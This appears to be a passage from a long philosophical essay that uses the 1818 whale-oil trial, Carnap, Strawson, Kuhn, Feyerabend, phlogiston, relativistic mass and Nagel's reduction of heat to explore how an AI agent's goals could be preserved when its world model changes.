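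The Mayor's Court heard the case on December 30 and 31. Maurice's lawyers presented evidence that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil, and cited scripture. Samuel Mitchill, a former senator who taught natural history and chemistry at Columbia, testified for Judd that "a whale is no more a fish than a man", and that only politicians and lawyers still pretended otherwise. The jury took fifteen minutes to find for Maurice. A newspaper report from the time joked that the whale's old friends the whalers had helped him keep his throne as King of Fishes against "the modern literati". The Headliners Foundation's *Is the Whale a Fish?* (2018) reprints the report.

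D. Graham Burnett's *Trying Leviathan* is the main study of the trial. The publisher's description, on the blog America Reads (2007), presents the case as a contest between the new science of taxonomy and a popular, biblical view of the whale. Burnett makes finer distinctions in his chapters, which cover common sense, the philosophers' whale, the whalers' own natural history and the "men of affairs". The zoologists perhaps had no single old concept to replace, because people who hunted whales, traded in their oil or read about them in the Bible each used the word differently.

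If a computer program had enforced the inspection law by looking up "fish" in the latest zoology, whale oil would have gone on sale uninspected once zoologists reclassified whales as mammals, and the penalty for three barrels would have dropped from $75 to nothing. Nobody would have asked whether whale oil was any less likely to be contaminated. A whale's lungs and warm blood have no bearing on whether a dishonest seller adulterates the oil.

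The jury kept applying the rule to the goods that people had called fish oil. In de Blanc's terms, it mapped "whale" in the new ontology to "fish" in the old one, even though the new ontology has its own class called "fish" that excludes whales. This preserved the classification common in the trade, but it is harder to say whether it preserved what the legislators valued.

There is only weak evidence about whether the jury got the legislators' goal right, and the best of it comes from what happened next. Judd asked for a new trial. Richard Riker, the judge, knew the legislature was considering a new fish oil bill, so he waited. The new law limited inspection to fish liver oil. Riker reasoned that the legislators would not have needed to narrow the law unless the old one had covered whale oil, and he refused the new trial. But legislators may narrow a law because they have changed their minds,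 or because a court has just read it more widely than they intended. In the first case, the jury got their goal right and the goal changed afterwards, while in the second, the jury preserved the meaning of a word but missed the goal. Maurice resigned because he thought his post was now worth too little, which suggests liver oil was only a small part of what he had been inspecting.

The verdict need not conflict with zoology. On Pinder's account, an explicatum replaces the old concept only in the relevant theoretical contexts, so a physicist who has given up "warmer" at work may still say at dinner that the potatoes are warmer than the carrots. Similarly, Mitchill could have lectured on *Piscis* and still paid for inspected fish oil, whale included. This defends Carnap against the jury, but it also means that his method can't help with the jury's question, because it improves concepts for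 scientific use and leaves everyday ones as they were. Dai's physics students keep their values in much the same way, by keeping the everyday model, but an agent that has only the new model can't do this.

### Strawson's objection

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1963 that explication cannot solve the problems that philosophers typically care about and serves only "to change the subject". He compared someone who is puzzled by an everyday concept and receives a scientific definition to a man who wishes he understood the human heart and receives a physiology textbook.

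Pinder thinks readers have mistaken these remarks for the whole objection and missed the argument behind them. Strawson's premise was that the concepts people use depend on what they use them for. Science is one highly specialized use of language, but people also use language to describe how things feel, judge people's characters and, in an example that fits Judd's case, plead in the law courts. A concept made for the narrower purposes of science therefore can't serve all the purposes of the everyday one. For example, if the same object feels warm to one man and cold to another, someone may wonder whether it is really either. Knowing the object's temperature doesn't help, because the puzzle is about sensations. Strawson also expected a solution to explain why the puzzle had seemed so convincing, which a new concept doesn't do just by avoiding the puzzle.

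The *Stanford Encyclopedia* article also sets out Carnap's reply. He thought that many traditional problems result from the vague language used to state them, and that a problem that disappears when restated more precisely was never real. He also denied that ordinary English has any special authority. People could have grown up speaking a quite different language, and since precise languages developed gradually out of imprecise ones, any sharp line between them is arbitrary.

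Carnap's own work on "confirmation" supports this reply. In 1945 Carl Hempel showed that several apparent truisms about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap found two concepts behind the one word. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H absolutely if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some fixed threshold. E confirms H incrementally if it makes H more probable than it was, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H). Some of the truisms concern absolute confirmation and others concern incremental confirmation. The absurd result comes from mixing them, so separating the two concepts removes the problem, with no obvious loss.

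Suppose a surgeon has a rule to operate only when a test confirms the diagnosis. One person in a thousand has the disease, and a positive test raises the probability to one in twenty. The test confirms the diagnosis incrementally, but not absolutely if the threshold is one half. On the incremental reading, the surgeon will operate on nineteen healthy people for every sick one. Carnap's distinction helps her see that her rule has two readings, but she still has to choose between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no explicatum is correct, and that one can only suit a purpose better than another. People have to discuss which one suits it better in a language other than those of the candidates, and an agent that has discarded its old ontology may have no such language left.

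Carnap's reply is therefore much weaker for goals than for puzzles. Someone whose puzzle disappears in a clearer language is better off. But when coins disappeared from the robot's model, its owner still wanted his change, and learning that "coin" was a vague word would not have helped him.

### What has to stay the same?

Philosophers now usually discuss explication as one form of conceptual engineering, the project of assessing and improving concepts. Brun (2016) distinguishes explication, which re-engineers concepts for theoretical purposes, from re-engineering for other purposes. Strawson's objection applies to all conceptual engineering, and several philosophers have tried to answer it by saying what a new concept must share with the old one.

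Herman Cappelen, in *Fixing Language* (2018), argues that topics are coarser than meanings, so people can keep talking about the same topic even when a word has come to apply to somewhat different things. A cook in 1818 and a cook today who both ask how long fish keeps are discussing one topic, even though "fish" used to cover whales. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, thinks this answers one version of the objection. Amie Thomasson and Michael Prinzing hold instead that a revised concept can continue the old one if it serves the same function. Brun reads Carnap's similarity requirement in a similar way. Pinder gives the example of philosophers who replace "proposition" with "set of possible worlds". They may believe that no proposition is literally a set, but they can make the replacement as long as the sets do the same job in their theory.

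Function seems the most promising of these for an agent with goals, and it explains the whale trial rather well. Zoologists used "fish" to group animals about which many generalizations held, while in the inspection law "fish oil" identified the barrels that needed checking. The same change to the concept could make it better for one purpose and useless for the other. But a concept has a function only for someone. Buyers wanted the words "fish oil" to protect them from bad oil, Maurice wanted to keep his post, and Judd would have preferred the words to cover as little as possible. Choosing which of these functions the new concept must serve therefore requires deciding whose goal counts.

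New technology can also separate functions that had always gone together. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a dying person's heart, lungs and brain stopped within minutes of each other, so nobody had to say which of them mattered to being dead. Mechanical ventilators then kept hearts beating in people whose brains had permanently stopped working. The definition of death mattered because doctors have a duty to treat the living and may take a heart for transplant only from the dead. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed a permanently nonfunctioning brain as a criterion of death. Its reasons included the burden on families and hospitals, and the controversies that the old criteria could cause over obtaining organs. These reasons concern how to treat patients, and nobody could have found them by examining brains more closely. The patient on the ventilator is an edge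 case like carbon-14, except that a machine created it.

An objector can always resist these replies to Strawson by insisting on a strict notion of sameness of subject. Belleri, in *'You're changing the subject'*, examines three strategies for answering him and finds that they all rely on a loose one. *The Old Problem Problem* concludes that the objection still lacks a fully satisfactory answer after more than sixty years.

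A loose notion is probably good enough for conversation, where people can notice and correct misunderstandings, but not for a maximizing agent. The robot that fills the jar with forged coins is still, loosely, on the topic of money. So a goal seems to call for a different order of priorities than a science does. Jonah Schupbach, whose work Pinder discusses, distinguishes explications that are as similar to the old concept as fruitfulness allows from those that are as fruitful as similarity allows. An agent that wants to keep its goal should put similarity first. It would still have to know which similarities matter, since temperature is similar to "warmer" for the milk but not for the bench.

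### Redefining "good"

The words discussed so far name things that people value, but philosophers have also tried to explicate value terms. In a doctoral thesis, Vermeulen recommends an updated version of Carnap's method for contested evaluative words such as "terrorism", where disagreement about the word hinders debate about what is right. The American philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton went further and proposed new definitions of "good" and "right".

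Brandt called his definition of "good" a reforming definition. As Velleman (1988) explains, he proposed that people use the word for what a person would want after "cognitive psychotherapy", and did not claim that ordinary people already mean this by it. Cognitive psychotherapy means confronting one's desires, repeatedly and vividly, with all the available relevant information. During the process, nobody may praise, reward or threaten the person or use evaluative language, so that only the facts influence the person's desires.

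Railton defines a person's good in a similar way in *Naturalism and prescriptivity* (1989). He observes that people support statements about what is good for someone with evidence and use them in explanations, as they do with other factual statements. To find out what is good for someone, we imagine an idealized version of that person with unlimited powers of thought and full knowledge of his circumstances, and ask what the idealized person would want the actual one to want. In Railton's example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, though he doesn't know it, and milk is hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

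Railton bases his account of moral rightness on this. As Sinclair (2006) puts it in *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics*, an action is morally right if and only if instrumentally rational agents with full and vivid information would approve of it if they gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. These interests are what is really good for people, like Lonnie's interest in clear fluids, rather than whatever they happen to crave.

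Sinclair describes two tests that Railton sets for such a definition, and they look a lot like similarity and fruitfulness. The new concept must keep most of the old one's role, including the connection between judging something right and being motivated to do it. Railton admits that his account changes the concept somewhat and calls it "tolerably revisionist". The new concept must also contribute to good empirical theories. Railton suggests that it can help to explain social unrest, because dissatisfaction builds up in a society that heavily discounts some group's interests.

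G. E. Moore's open question argument of 1903 is a well-known obstacle to definitions of this kind. Suppose someone defines goodness as whatever most promotes human welfare. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* explains, a person can grant that something promotes welfare and still sensibly ask whether it is good, although nobody can sensibly ask whether an unmarried man is a bachelor. Moore concluded that the definition must be false. A reforming definition escapes this argument because it makes no claim about what the word already means. But we can still ask whether to accept the reform, and Strawson's complaint applies again, since a person who asked what is good has been told what informed people would want.

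Sinclair doubts that Railton's account passes the empirical test. If rightness is the disposition to win approval from ideal agents, then using it to explain unrest gives causal power to highly idealized circumstances that never occur. If rightness is whatever feature of actions would produce that approval, Railton has given no reason to expect a scientific theory to include this feature in its own right.

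The test has a further problem for anyone who hopes to preserve values. Infants, animals and people not yet born have interests, but they do not riot. A concept that weighted interests by a group's ability to cause trouble might well predict unrest better than Railton's, which counts all interests equally. That is no reason to think it a better account of what is right, but the test, like de Blanc's formula, rewards prediction, so it could favor the concept that is worse at preserving values.

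Replacing the concept of value also differs from keeping a goal while the world model changes. De Blanc's method keeps the utility function and translates the states, whereas a reforming definition replaces the utility function and leaves the states alone. For example, the owner of a coin-collecting robot could decide that it should pursue whatever he would want if he were fully informed. The model would still contain every coin and nothing would crash, but nine coins in the jar might no longer score higher than eight.

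Informed desire does not by itself solve the problem of the changing model. The agent would ask what a fully informed person wants, but such a person already describes the world in the best available terms, so their desires must already have survived the change. If Dai is right that human values might have no principled translation into the terms of physics, a person who took in all of physics as vividly as Brandt requires might end up wanting nothing. By Brandt's definition, nothing would then be good for that person, and the definition gives no grounds for calling this outcome a mistake. One of Velleman's objections to Brandt is that the same facts can affect people's desires differently depending on how they are represented, so "all the relevant information" does not determine a single set of desires. An ontology is a way of representing the facts, so a change of ontology might change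 what a fully informed person wants even if nobody learned anything new.

Even a perfect definition of "good" would leave a gap between knowing what is good and pursuing it. Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) defends a realist account of value and does not reduce value to anything else. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) replies that someone who knows all the facts about value still has to decide whether to consult them when working out what to do. He thinks this problem is avoided only by certain non-cognitivists, who treat what one ought to do and what to do as the same question. The gap may be small for people, since most of them want to do what they believe is good. Dai's robot has no such desire, so even if it learned Railton's definition and used it to predict strikes and revolutions with great accuracy, it would go on collecting coins.

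## Mass, phlogiston and Kuhn's incommensurability

People choosing between an old concept and its replacement need a language that can describe both. Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists may have no such language after a revolution. He called the theories on either side incommensurable, a term from Greek geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length goes into both a whole number of times. We can still compare them and see that the diagonal is longer, and Kuhn insisted that people can compare incommensurable theories too.

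The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* explains that Kuhn's 1962 version of incommensurability covered three kinds of change. After a revolution, scientists work on different problems and judge solutions by different standards. They keep many of the old words but change their meanings. Most controversially, Kuhn claimed that they also work in a different world, so that a Newtonian sees a pendulum where an Aristotelian saw a weight falling with difficulty.

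The changed meanings matter most for a goal. In Ptolemy's astronomy, the planets circle the earth, and they include the sun and the moon but not the earth. After Copernicus, the earth is a planet, and the sun and the moon are not. Suppose a king has ordered his astronomer to record the position of every planet each day. If the astronomer reads the order in Copernicus's terms, he will stop recording the sun and the moon, on which the calendar depends. The order will also now cover the earth, which has no position in the sky for someone standing on it.

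### Kuhn's narrower version

Kuhn later restricted his claim to small groups of terms that scientists use to sort things into kinds. He held that such terms obey a no-overlap principle, which allows two kinds to share members only if one contains the other. Every dog is a mammal, but nothing is both a dog and a cat. Ptolemy's and Copernicus's planets share Mars and four other members, but neither group contains the other. An astronomer who tried to use both kinds would expect Mars to circle both the earth and the sun. In the terms used earlier, the move from Ptolemy's planets to Copernicus's is a cross-cutting change.

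The king's order can survive the change because he wanted to know about the bodies that wander among the stars, and an astronomer of either school can list them. Kuhn would not have denied this. His *Dubbing and Redubbing*, first prepared in 1986, defines incommensurability as untranslatability, where translation means using a manual that replaces each string of words with another and keeps every statement true. Kuhn thought anyone could learn the older language with enough effort, as he had done to make sense of Aristotle, and then use each language separately.

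When scientific texts do need translating, Kuhn thought the task was much like translating poetry. Some sentences have several possible renderings, none of them complete, and the translator has to decide "which aspects of the original it is most important to preserve". Standards of responsibility guide this decision but don't determine it. This is close to Dai's doubt that a principled translation of human values exists, though Kuhn was writing about the truth of statements. A bad decision also has further consequences for an agent translating its own goal than for a historian misreading Aristotle, because the agent will act on the mistranslated goal.

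Kuhn also described how people can use a word in the same way for years without noticing that they would later disagree about it. Physics students might learn "mass" from Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and then discover the law of gravity by observation. Or they might learn it from the law of gravity and then discover the second law. Both groups agree about every object in the laboratory. But if astronomers found the moon straying from its predicted path, the first group could consider changing the law of gravity but would be bound by their language to keep the second law. The second group could consider changing the second law but would have to keep the law of gravity.

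The same could happen with a goal. Two robots that learned the word "coin" from different examples could learn the two rules described earlier, which disagree only about forgeries. Until a forgery turned up, their owner could not tell which robot had learned which rule.

### Impetus and momentum

The Austrian philosopher Paul Feyerabend also began writing about incommensurability in 1962, and he made a more sweeping claim. In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, he argues that when scientists move from one general theory to a wider one, there is "a complete replacement of the ontology". He argued mainly against the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who held that an older theory's laws follow logically from those of the theory that reduces it.

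One of Feyerabend's examples is impetus. Medieval physicists wondered why a stone keeps moving after it leaves the hand, since they believed all motion needs a mover. Some of them proposed that the hand gives the stone an inner force, its impetus, which air resistance and the stone's weight gradually use up. In empty space, with nothing to use it up, the impetus would stay constant and the stone would move at a constant speed. Newton predicted the same motion, and momentum in his physics, which is mass times velocity, has the same measure as impetus.

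Feyerabend argued that momentum nevertheless differs from impetus. Impetus pushes the stone along, while momentum results from the stone's motion, and in Newton's physics a stone moving steadily through empty space needs no push. One could try to define impetus in Newton's terms as the force that keeps the stone moving steadily, but by the second law that force is zero. One could instead add a law that wherever there is momentum there is an equal amount of impetus. A medieval physicist could accept that law, but a Newtonian would have to reject it, because it posits a force he thinks does not exist. Feyerabend concluded that nobody can derive the old law from Newton's theory, even though the old law is right about how the stone moves.

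Suppose, though, that a gunner trained in the old physics wants to give his cannonballs as much impetus as possible. When he learns Newton's physics, he can aim for momentum instead and still prefer the same shots, even though he no longer believes that impetus exists. Feyerabend objected to the extra law because it is false, but a translation map for goals doesn't have to be true, because it only determines what the agent will prefer. So Feyerabend could be entirely right about derivation, and the gunner could still translate his goal from the old theory to the new one.

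This works because the gunner cared about knocking down walls. Feyerabend compares impetus to the vital force that people once thought moved living things. Momentum would be no use to someone who threw stones to fill them with something like life.

Feyerabend, whose argument Pärnpuu later brought to the AI problem, allowed that a person may use both sets of concepts on different occasions, but not in the same argument. Dai's physics students follow this rule when they calculate with particles at one time and worry about their friends at another. An agent that plans would have more trouble, because it has to predict the results of an action and then judge how good they are. If it predicts in the new terms and judges in the old ones, it is using both in one argument. It can't always look at the situation and describe it afresh in the old language, as a bilingual historian might, because the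 situations it is comparing do not exist yet. It has only a description in the new terms, so it needs something like de Blanc's map to turn that description into a value.

Feyerabend thought it undesirable to preserve ordinary usage as knowledge advances, and he took violations of it as a sign of real progress when they come with a new point of view. Some goals do benefit from such changes. People once used "up" for a single direction in space, the same everywhere, so some thought anyone on the far side of a round earth would fall off. In that sense of the word, smoke leaving a chimney in New Zealand goes down. The later meaning, "away from the earth's center", suited anyone who wanted smoke to go up and out of the house. But this was luck, because Feyerabend's test for a new concept is whether it belongs to a better theory. The zoologists' concept of fish passed that test too.

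### What did "phlogiston" refer to?

Many philosophers replied to Kuhn and Feyerabend that the truth of a statement depends on what its words refer to, and that words can keep referring to the same things when theories about those things change. On the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed, people first attach a word to a sample. The word then applies to anything of the same kind, whatever people believe about that kind. Nobody in 1750 knew that water contains hydrogen and oxygen, but according to Putnam the word "water" already referred to H₂O.

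Putnam wanted a theory like this to protect the view that scientific theories are about real things. *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (Cummiskey, 2010) quotes his worry that if no term in the science of fifty years ago referred to anything, then probably no term in today's science does either. He thought a theory of reference should block that inference. He was not asking what people wanted from the things scientific theories describe.

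Kuhn objected that chemists in 1750 still considered being liquid essential to water, whereas H₂O includes ice and steam. Modern science can pick out what they called water, but only with a longer description such as "closely packed H₂O particles in rapid relative motion". Someone then has to decide which properties belong in the description, a decision the causal theory was supposed to make unnecessary. For a miller who wants his pond full of water, the properties that make it liquid matter most, because his wheel won't turn when the pond freezes, even though the amount of H₂O is unchanged.

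Phlogiston is a harder case. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things give off this substance, and that air can hold only so much of it. They thought a candle in a closed jar goes out, and a mouse in the jar dies, because the air has become full of phlogiston. In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley collected a gas, now called oxygen, in which candles burned unusually brightly. He named it "dephlogisticated air".

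Suppose a doctor of the time tells an assistant to keep phlogiston away from a patient. On a crude causal theory, "phlogiston" refers to whatever is really responsible for burning, which is roughly oxygen. An assistant who followed that theory would keep oxygen away from the patient, preserving the word's reference by his own theory but killing the person the order was meant to protect. If "phlogiston" instead refers to nothing, the assistant obeys the order whatever he does, even if he leaves the windows shut.

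Writing about Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" in 1978, the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed that different tokens of a term, meaning particular uses of it, can refer to different things. When Priestley described how it felt to breathe the new gas, he was talking about what was in his apparatus, so the term referred to oxygen. When he used it for whatever remains after phlogiston has left the air, it referred to nothing, because phlogiston doesn't exist. This lets a historian credit Priestley with true statements about oxygen even though his theory was wrong.

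Kitcher's account depends on telling which tokens refer, which is difficult because Priestley saw no difference between them. He thought the gas in the jar was air without phlogiston, so he would have said he was talking about both.

This difficulty matters in practice when a goal is written down. Suppose a doctor's written order is "give the patient dephlogisticated air". The order contains a single token of the term, and the assistant has to apply it to every later case. If it refers to the kind of gas in Priestley's jar, he should fetch oxygen. If it refers to air from which someone has removed phlogiston, he can't obey the order. If it refers to any air with no phlogiston in it, every gas qualifies, including carbon dioxide. On Kitcher's account, the reference depends on what the speaker had in mind on that occasion. That seems right, but the doctor had the patient's breathing in mind,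 and an assistant who knows this doesn't need a theory of reference.

Some recent work on phlogiston looks for continuity in structure. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, argues that phlogiston theory described part of the world's causal structure correctly. He thinks some of its central terms can count as referring, but he doesn't think the defence of realism depends mainly on reference. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, rebuild the phlogiston and oxygen theories as formal classification systems and find substantial continuity between their structures.

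A goal can be translated from one ontology to another when the two share structure. When phlogiston theory describes a metal as giving off phlogiston, modern chemistry usually describes it as taking up oxygen. A blacksmith who wants to keep the phlogiston in his iron can therefore keep oxygen out of it, which prevents rust. De Blanc's algorithm looks for this kind of match. But this match pairs the presence of one substance with the absence of another, so it would give a collector who wants a bottle of phlogiston only a bottle without oxygen.

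### One kilogram at 0.6 of the speed of light

The word "phlogiston" may have too few things to refer to, while Newton's word "mass" has too many. Kuhn used "mass" in 1962 to argue that Newton's laws are not simply a special case of Einstein's, even though they give almost the same results at low speeds. Newtonian mass is conserved, while Einsteinian mass is convertible with energy. *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2010) reprints the passage, in which Kuhn says that even at low speeds we must not think of the two as the same.

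Relativity in fact offers two successors to Newton's quantity. A body's rest mass is the mass it has when measured by someone moving along with it, and it does not depend on speed. Its relativistic mass grows with speed *v* according to the formula

relativistic mass = rest mass ÷ √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. Newton believed that a body's mass stays the same however fast it moves, which is true of rest mass. He also believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true at all speeds only of relativistic mass. Neither quantity has both properties.

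In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field argued that there is no fact about whether Newtonians used "mass" to refer to relativistic mass or rest mass. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, we should see such a term as "partially referring" to both. Field counted a statement about mass as true if it holds on both readings, false if it fails on both, and otherwise neither true nor false.

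Suppose an agent that learned Newton's physics wants to increase the mass of a 1 kg lump of iron, and then learns relativity. It could accelerate the lump to 0.6 of the speed of light, which would give it a relativistic mass of 1 ÷ √(1 − 0.6²) = 1.25 kg, or it could weld on another 100 grams of iron.

| Action | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the lump alone | 1 kg | 1 kg |
| Accelerate it to 0.6*c* | 1 kg | 1.25 kg |
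| Weld on 100 g of iron | 1.1 kg | 1.1 kg |

If the goal is about relativistic mass, the agent should accelerate the lump, even though this takes about as much energy as a five-megaton hydrogen bomb releases. If the goal is about rest mass, accelerating the lump achieves nothing, and the agent should weld instead. Under Newton's physics, the agent had no reason to distinguish these goals, so it could have pursued "mass" for years without favoring either one.

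On Field's account, "welding increases the lump's mass" is true, and "accelerating it increases its mass" is neither true nor false. So the agent can accept everything Field says about the word "mass" and still not know whether to accelerate the lump. Field wanted to explain how Newtonians could have said so many true things with a word that had no single reference, and he could do that without choosing a reference for it.

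One could turn Field's rule into a cautious policy under which the agent does only what serves the goal on both readings, so it would weld. This policy is attractive when such an option exists, but it gives no guidance when an action improves the result on one reading and worsens it on the other. The agent could also average the readings, as de Blanc's map does. With equal weights, accelerating scores 1.125 and welding scores 1.1, so the agent would build the accelerator. It would prefer welding only if relativistic mass had a weight below 0.4, and Field's account doesn't include weights.

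The owner's reasons for wanting the iron would settle the matter quickly. If he wants it as ballast for a boat, a lump moving at 180,000 kilometers a second is no use to him. If he wants something that is hard to deflect as it flies past, speed does help, because the force needed to deflect a moving body grows with its relativistic mass.

Physicists today mostly use "mass" for rest mass, but they chose that usage because it makes their theory easier to work with, as the zoologists did with "fish". That alone is not enough reason for the agent to follow them. Rest mass also differs from the quantity of matter, which is how Kuhn says teachers usually introduce the word. Heating a kilogram of iron by 100 degrees raises its rest mass by about half a billionth of a gram without adding any atoms, so heating the iron would not satisfy an owner who wanted more of it.

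As Feyerabend pointed out, mass in Newton's physics belongs to the body itself, while in relativity it is a relation between the body and a coordinate system. Someone traveling alongside the moving lump would still measure 1 kg. To use relativistic mass as a goal, the agent therefore has to decide whose measurements count. The original goal didn't specify this because Newtonian mass is the same for every observer. If the agent's own measurements count, it can increase the lump's mass by accelerating itself instead of the lump.

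Norton offers a reason to think that reference is often more stable than Kuhn believed. If a bag of coins that each weigh about five grams weighs 49 or 51 grams, we conclude that it holds ten coins, because the number of coins must be whole. Similarly, a theory can be quite wrong and still be about the same thing if the possible referents of its terms are far apart, whereas a small change in theory can change what a word refers to if they are close together. Norton argues that Kuhn's claim about mass fails if the possible referents are far apart. That may be a good answer to someone who fears that Newton and Einstein were discussing unrelated things, but it helps the agent less, because the agent can still choose the wrong one of two well-defined quantities.

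A better theory of reference might give a way to choose between them, but philosophers would have to agree on the theory. *Meta-Incommensurability between Theories of Meaning* argues that different chemical theories may require wholly incompatible theories of reference. An agent that changed its theory of reference along with its chemistry could end up with a different goal for reasons unrelated to what its owner wanted.

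### Kuhn's five values

Kuhn did write about values, although he used the word for something else. Critics of his 1962 book accused him of reducing the choice between theories to mob psychology. He answered them in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, an essay in his 1977 collection *The Essential Tension*, by listing five characteristics of a good theory:

- Accuracy: its consequences agree with existing observations.
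- Consistency: it fits together with itself and with other accepted theories.
- Scope: it explains more than scientists designed it to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads to new discoveries.

Kuhn agreed with the traditional view that scientists share these standards and should use them. But he thought they work as values that guide a choice rather than as rules that dictate it, because they are imprecise and often conflict. For example, the oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which phlogiston theorists had hardly tried to do, but only the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. Chemists who disagreed about which of these successes mattered more could all claim to be following the evidence.

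Simplicity was no easier to apply. Copernicus needed one circle per planet to explain the general pattern of the planets' movements, and Ptolemy needed two. But calculating a planet's position on a given night took about as much work in either system.

Kuhn's five standards are values for choosing a theory, whereas the goals in an ontological crisis are stated in a theory's terms. Two chemists could rank the standards identically and both adopt the oxygen theory, while one wants to ventilate mines and the other to put out fires.

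Kuhn's values can survive a change of theory more easily than the goals of Dai's robot can. People can ask whether a theory agrees with observation without using the word "phlogiston" or "oxygen", even if scientists come to apply that standard differently after the change from one to the other. Colthurst tries to give an agent similar standards for choosing its next goal, through meta-preferences for utility functions that are smooth, symmetric or simple. Kuhn's examples suggest that these standards, too, would be applied in different ways. For the iron lump, simplicity can favor rest mass, because it doesn't require a coordinate system, or relativistic mass, because it keeps Newton's formula for momentum.

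### MacIntyre's epistemological crises

Alasdair MacIntyre came closer than Kuhn or Feyerabend to describing an agent whose goals are in trouble, because his cases begin with people who have something at stake. His *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (1977) describes a man who believes that his employers and colleagues value him highly until he is suddenly fired, and another whose supposed friends vote to keep him out of their club. Each discovers that he has misread the people around him, perhaps for years, and no longer knows how to read them.

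MacIntyre's main example is Hamlet, who comes home to find his father dead and his mother married to his uncle. Hamlet could see himself as a son in a revenge story or a prince in a struggle for power, among other things. He has to know what counts as evidence to decide which story he is in, but what counts as evidence depends on the story. What he should do also depends on the story, so unlike de Blanc's agent, he can't work out the facts first and then consult his goals.

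On MacIntyre's account, a person gets out of such a crisis by constructing a new narrative. It must let him understand both how he could reasonably have held his old beliefs and how they could have misled him so badly (quoted in a summary on the blog Christian Integration, 2009). For example, the man who lost his job might realize that his manager praised him only while one important client was asking for him by name, which explains why he felt secure and why he was wrong to.

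MacIntyre extended this account to science and to whole traditions of thought. According to *More about MacIntyre* (2006), a blog post, the essay compares an individual's moral crisis to an intellectual crisis in a community of inquirers. Against Kuhn, MacIntyre denied that paradigms are completely incommensurable. He argued that scientists can tell a continuous story from before a crisis to after it, and that later stories can be more adequate than earlier ones. Lutz, in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, traces the view of rationality in all of MacIntyre's later philosophy to this essay.

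De Blanc's algorithm searches for a map that makes two models predict each other well. MacIntyre also requires an explanation, from the new point of view, of what the old one got right and wrong. An agent that had to meet this condition could not switch to a better predictor found by blind search without working out how the new model relates to the old. That would answer part of Colthurst's complaint about de Blanc, since an agent with such an explanation would already have much of what it needs to build a map.

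However, the explanation covers the person's beliefs but not his commitments. The man who lost his job now understands why he thought his colleagues respected him. He might still want the respect of colleagues and look for it at another firm, or he might decide that he should never have cared what they thought. The story about the client fits either decision. MacIntyre's condition allows a person to keep, revise or drop an old commitment, provided he can make sense of having held it.

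MacIntyre did see that people can agree about what a word refers to and still be divided by it. *More about MacIntyre* recounts his example of someone in Ireland in 1700 who belongs to both the native Irish community and the community of English plantation owners. When speaking to the Irish, he must call one city Doire Colmcille, after Saint Columba, while the English call it Londonderry. Both names refer to the same place, but each expresses a different view of whose city it is. If he promised one community to defend the city, he would not satisfy them by defending it as the other community understands it.

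The agent with the lump of iron could fully meet MacIntyre's condition and still not know whether to build an accelerator. It could give a good narrative of how the old concept of mass arose and why it misled people. At the speed at which the earth orbits the sun, about thirty kilometers a second, the rest mass and relativistic mass of a 1 kg body differ by only five millionths of a gram. Newton and his successors worked with bodies for which the difference was too small to notice, so they reasonably treated the two as one quantity. They went wrong only in assuming that this would hold at any speed.

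## Heat and kinetic energy: reducing one theory to another

Ernest Nagel, the philosopher Feyerabend was mainly arguing against, thought that a new theory can explain an older one and leave the older theory's terms in use. He called this kind of explanation the reduction of one theory to another, and his book *The Structure of Science* (1961) sets out what it requires. His main example was heat. Nineteenth-century physicists had shown that laws about the temperature of gases follow from laws about moving molecules.

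Nagel describes a layman who can take the temperature of a glass of milk. The layman then reads that the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy (energy of motion) of its molecules, although no single molecule has a temperature. He may conclude that hot and cold are only appearances, or that the molecules are a fiction. Nagel thought people reach such conclusions because they haven't looked at how the reduction works.

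### From molecules to the gas law

The law to be explained is the Boyle-Charles law, pV = NkT, where p is the pressure, V the volume and T the absolute temperature of a gas with N molecules, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Mechanics has no term for temperature, but physicists can calculate the pressure without one.

Suppose a cubic box with sides of length L and volume V contains molecules of mass m. A molecule that hits a wall at speed v, measured perpendicular to the wall, bounces back and gives the wall a momentum of 2mv. It hits the same wall again after crossing the box twice, which takes 2L/v seconds, so it exerts an average force of mv²/L. Dividing by the wall's area gives a pressure of mv²/V. If the molecules move equally in all directions, motion perpendicular to the wall accounts for a third of their total kinetic energy, E. Adding up the pressure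 from all the molecules therefore gives pV = 2E/3, where p is the total pressure.

This result matches the gas law if 2E/3 = NkT. But nobody can derive that equation from mechanics alone, because mechanics has no term for temperature and, with trivial exceptions, a valid deduction can't introduce a term that its premises lack. So Nagel set two formal conditions for a reduction. Assumptions must link each term that the new theory lacks to terms it has, and the old laws must follow logically from the new theory and these assumptions. Philosophers now call these assumptions bridge laws.

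Nagel asked what kind of statement this bridge law is. It can't be true because of what its words mean, since people who say that their milk is at ten degrees are not talking about molecules. It works as a convention if it is a physicist's only link between the theory and measurements. But if the physicist can calculate the molecules' energy another way, such as from the viscosity of gases, the law becomes a hypothesis that an experiment could refute.

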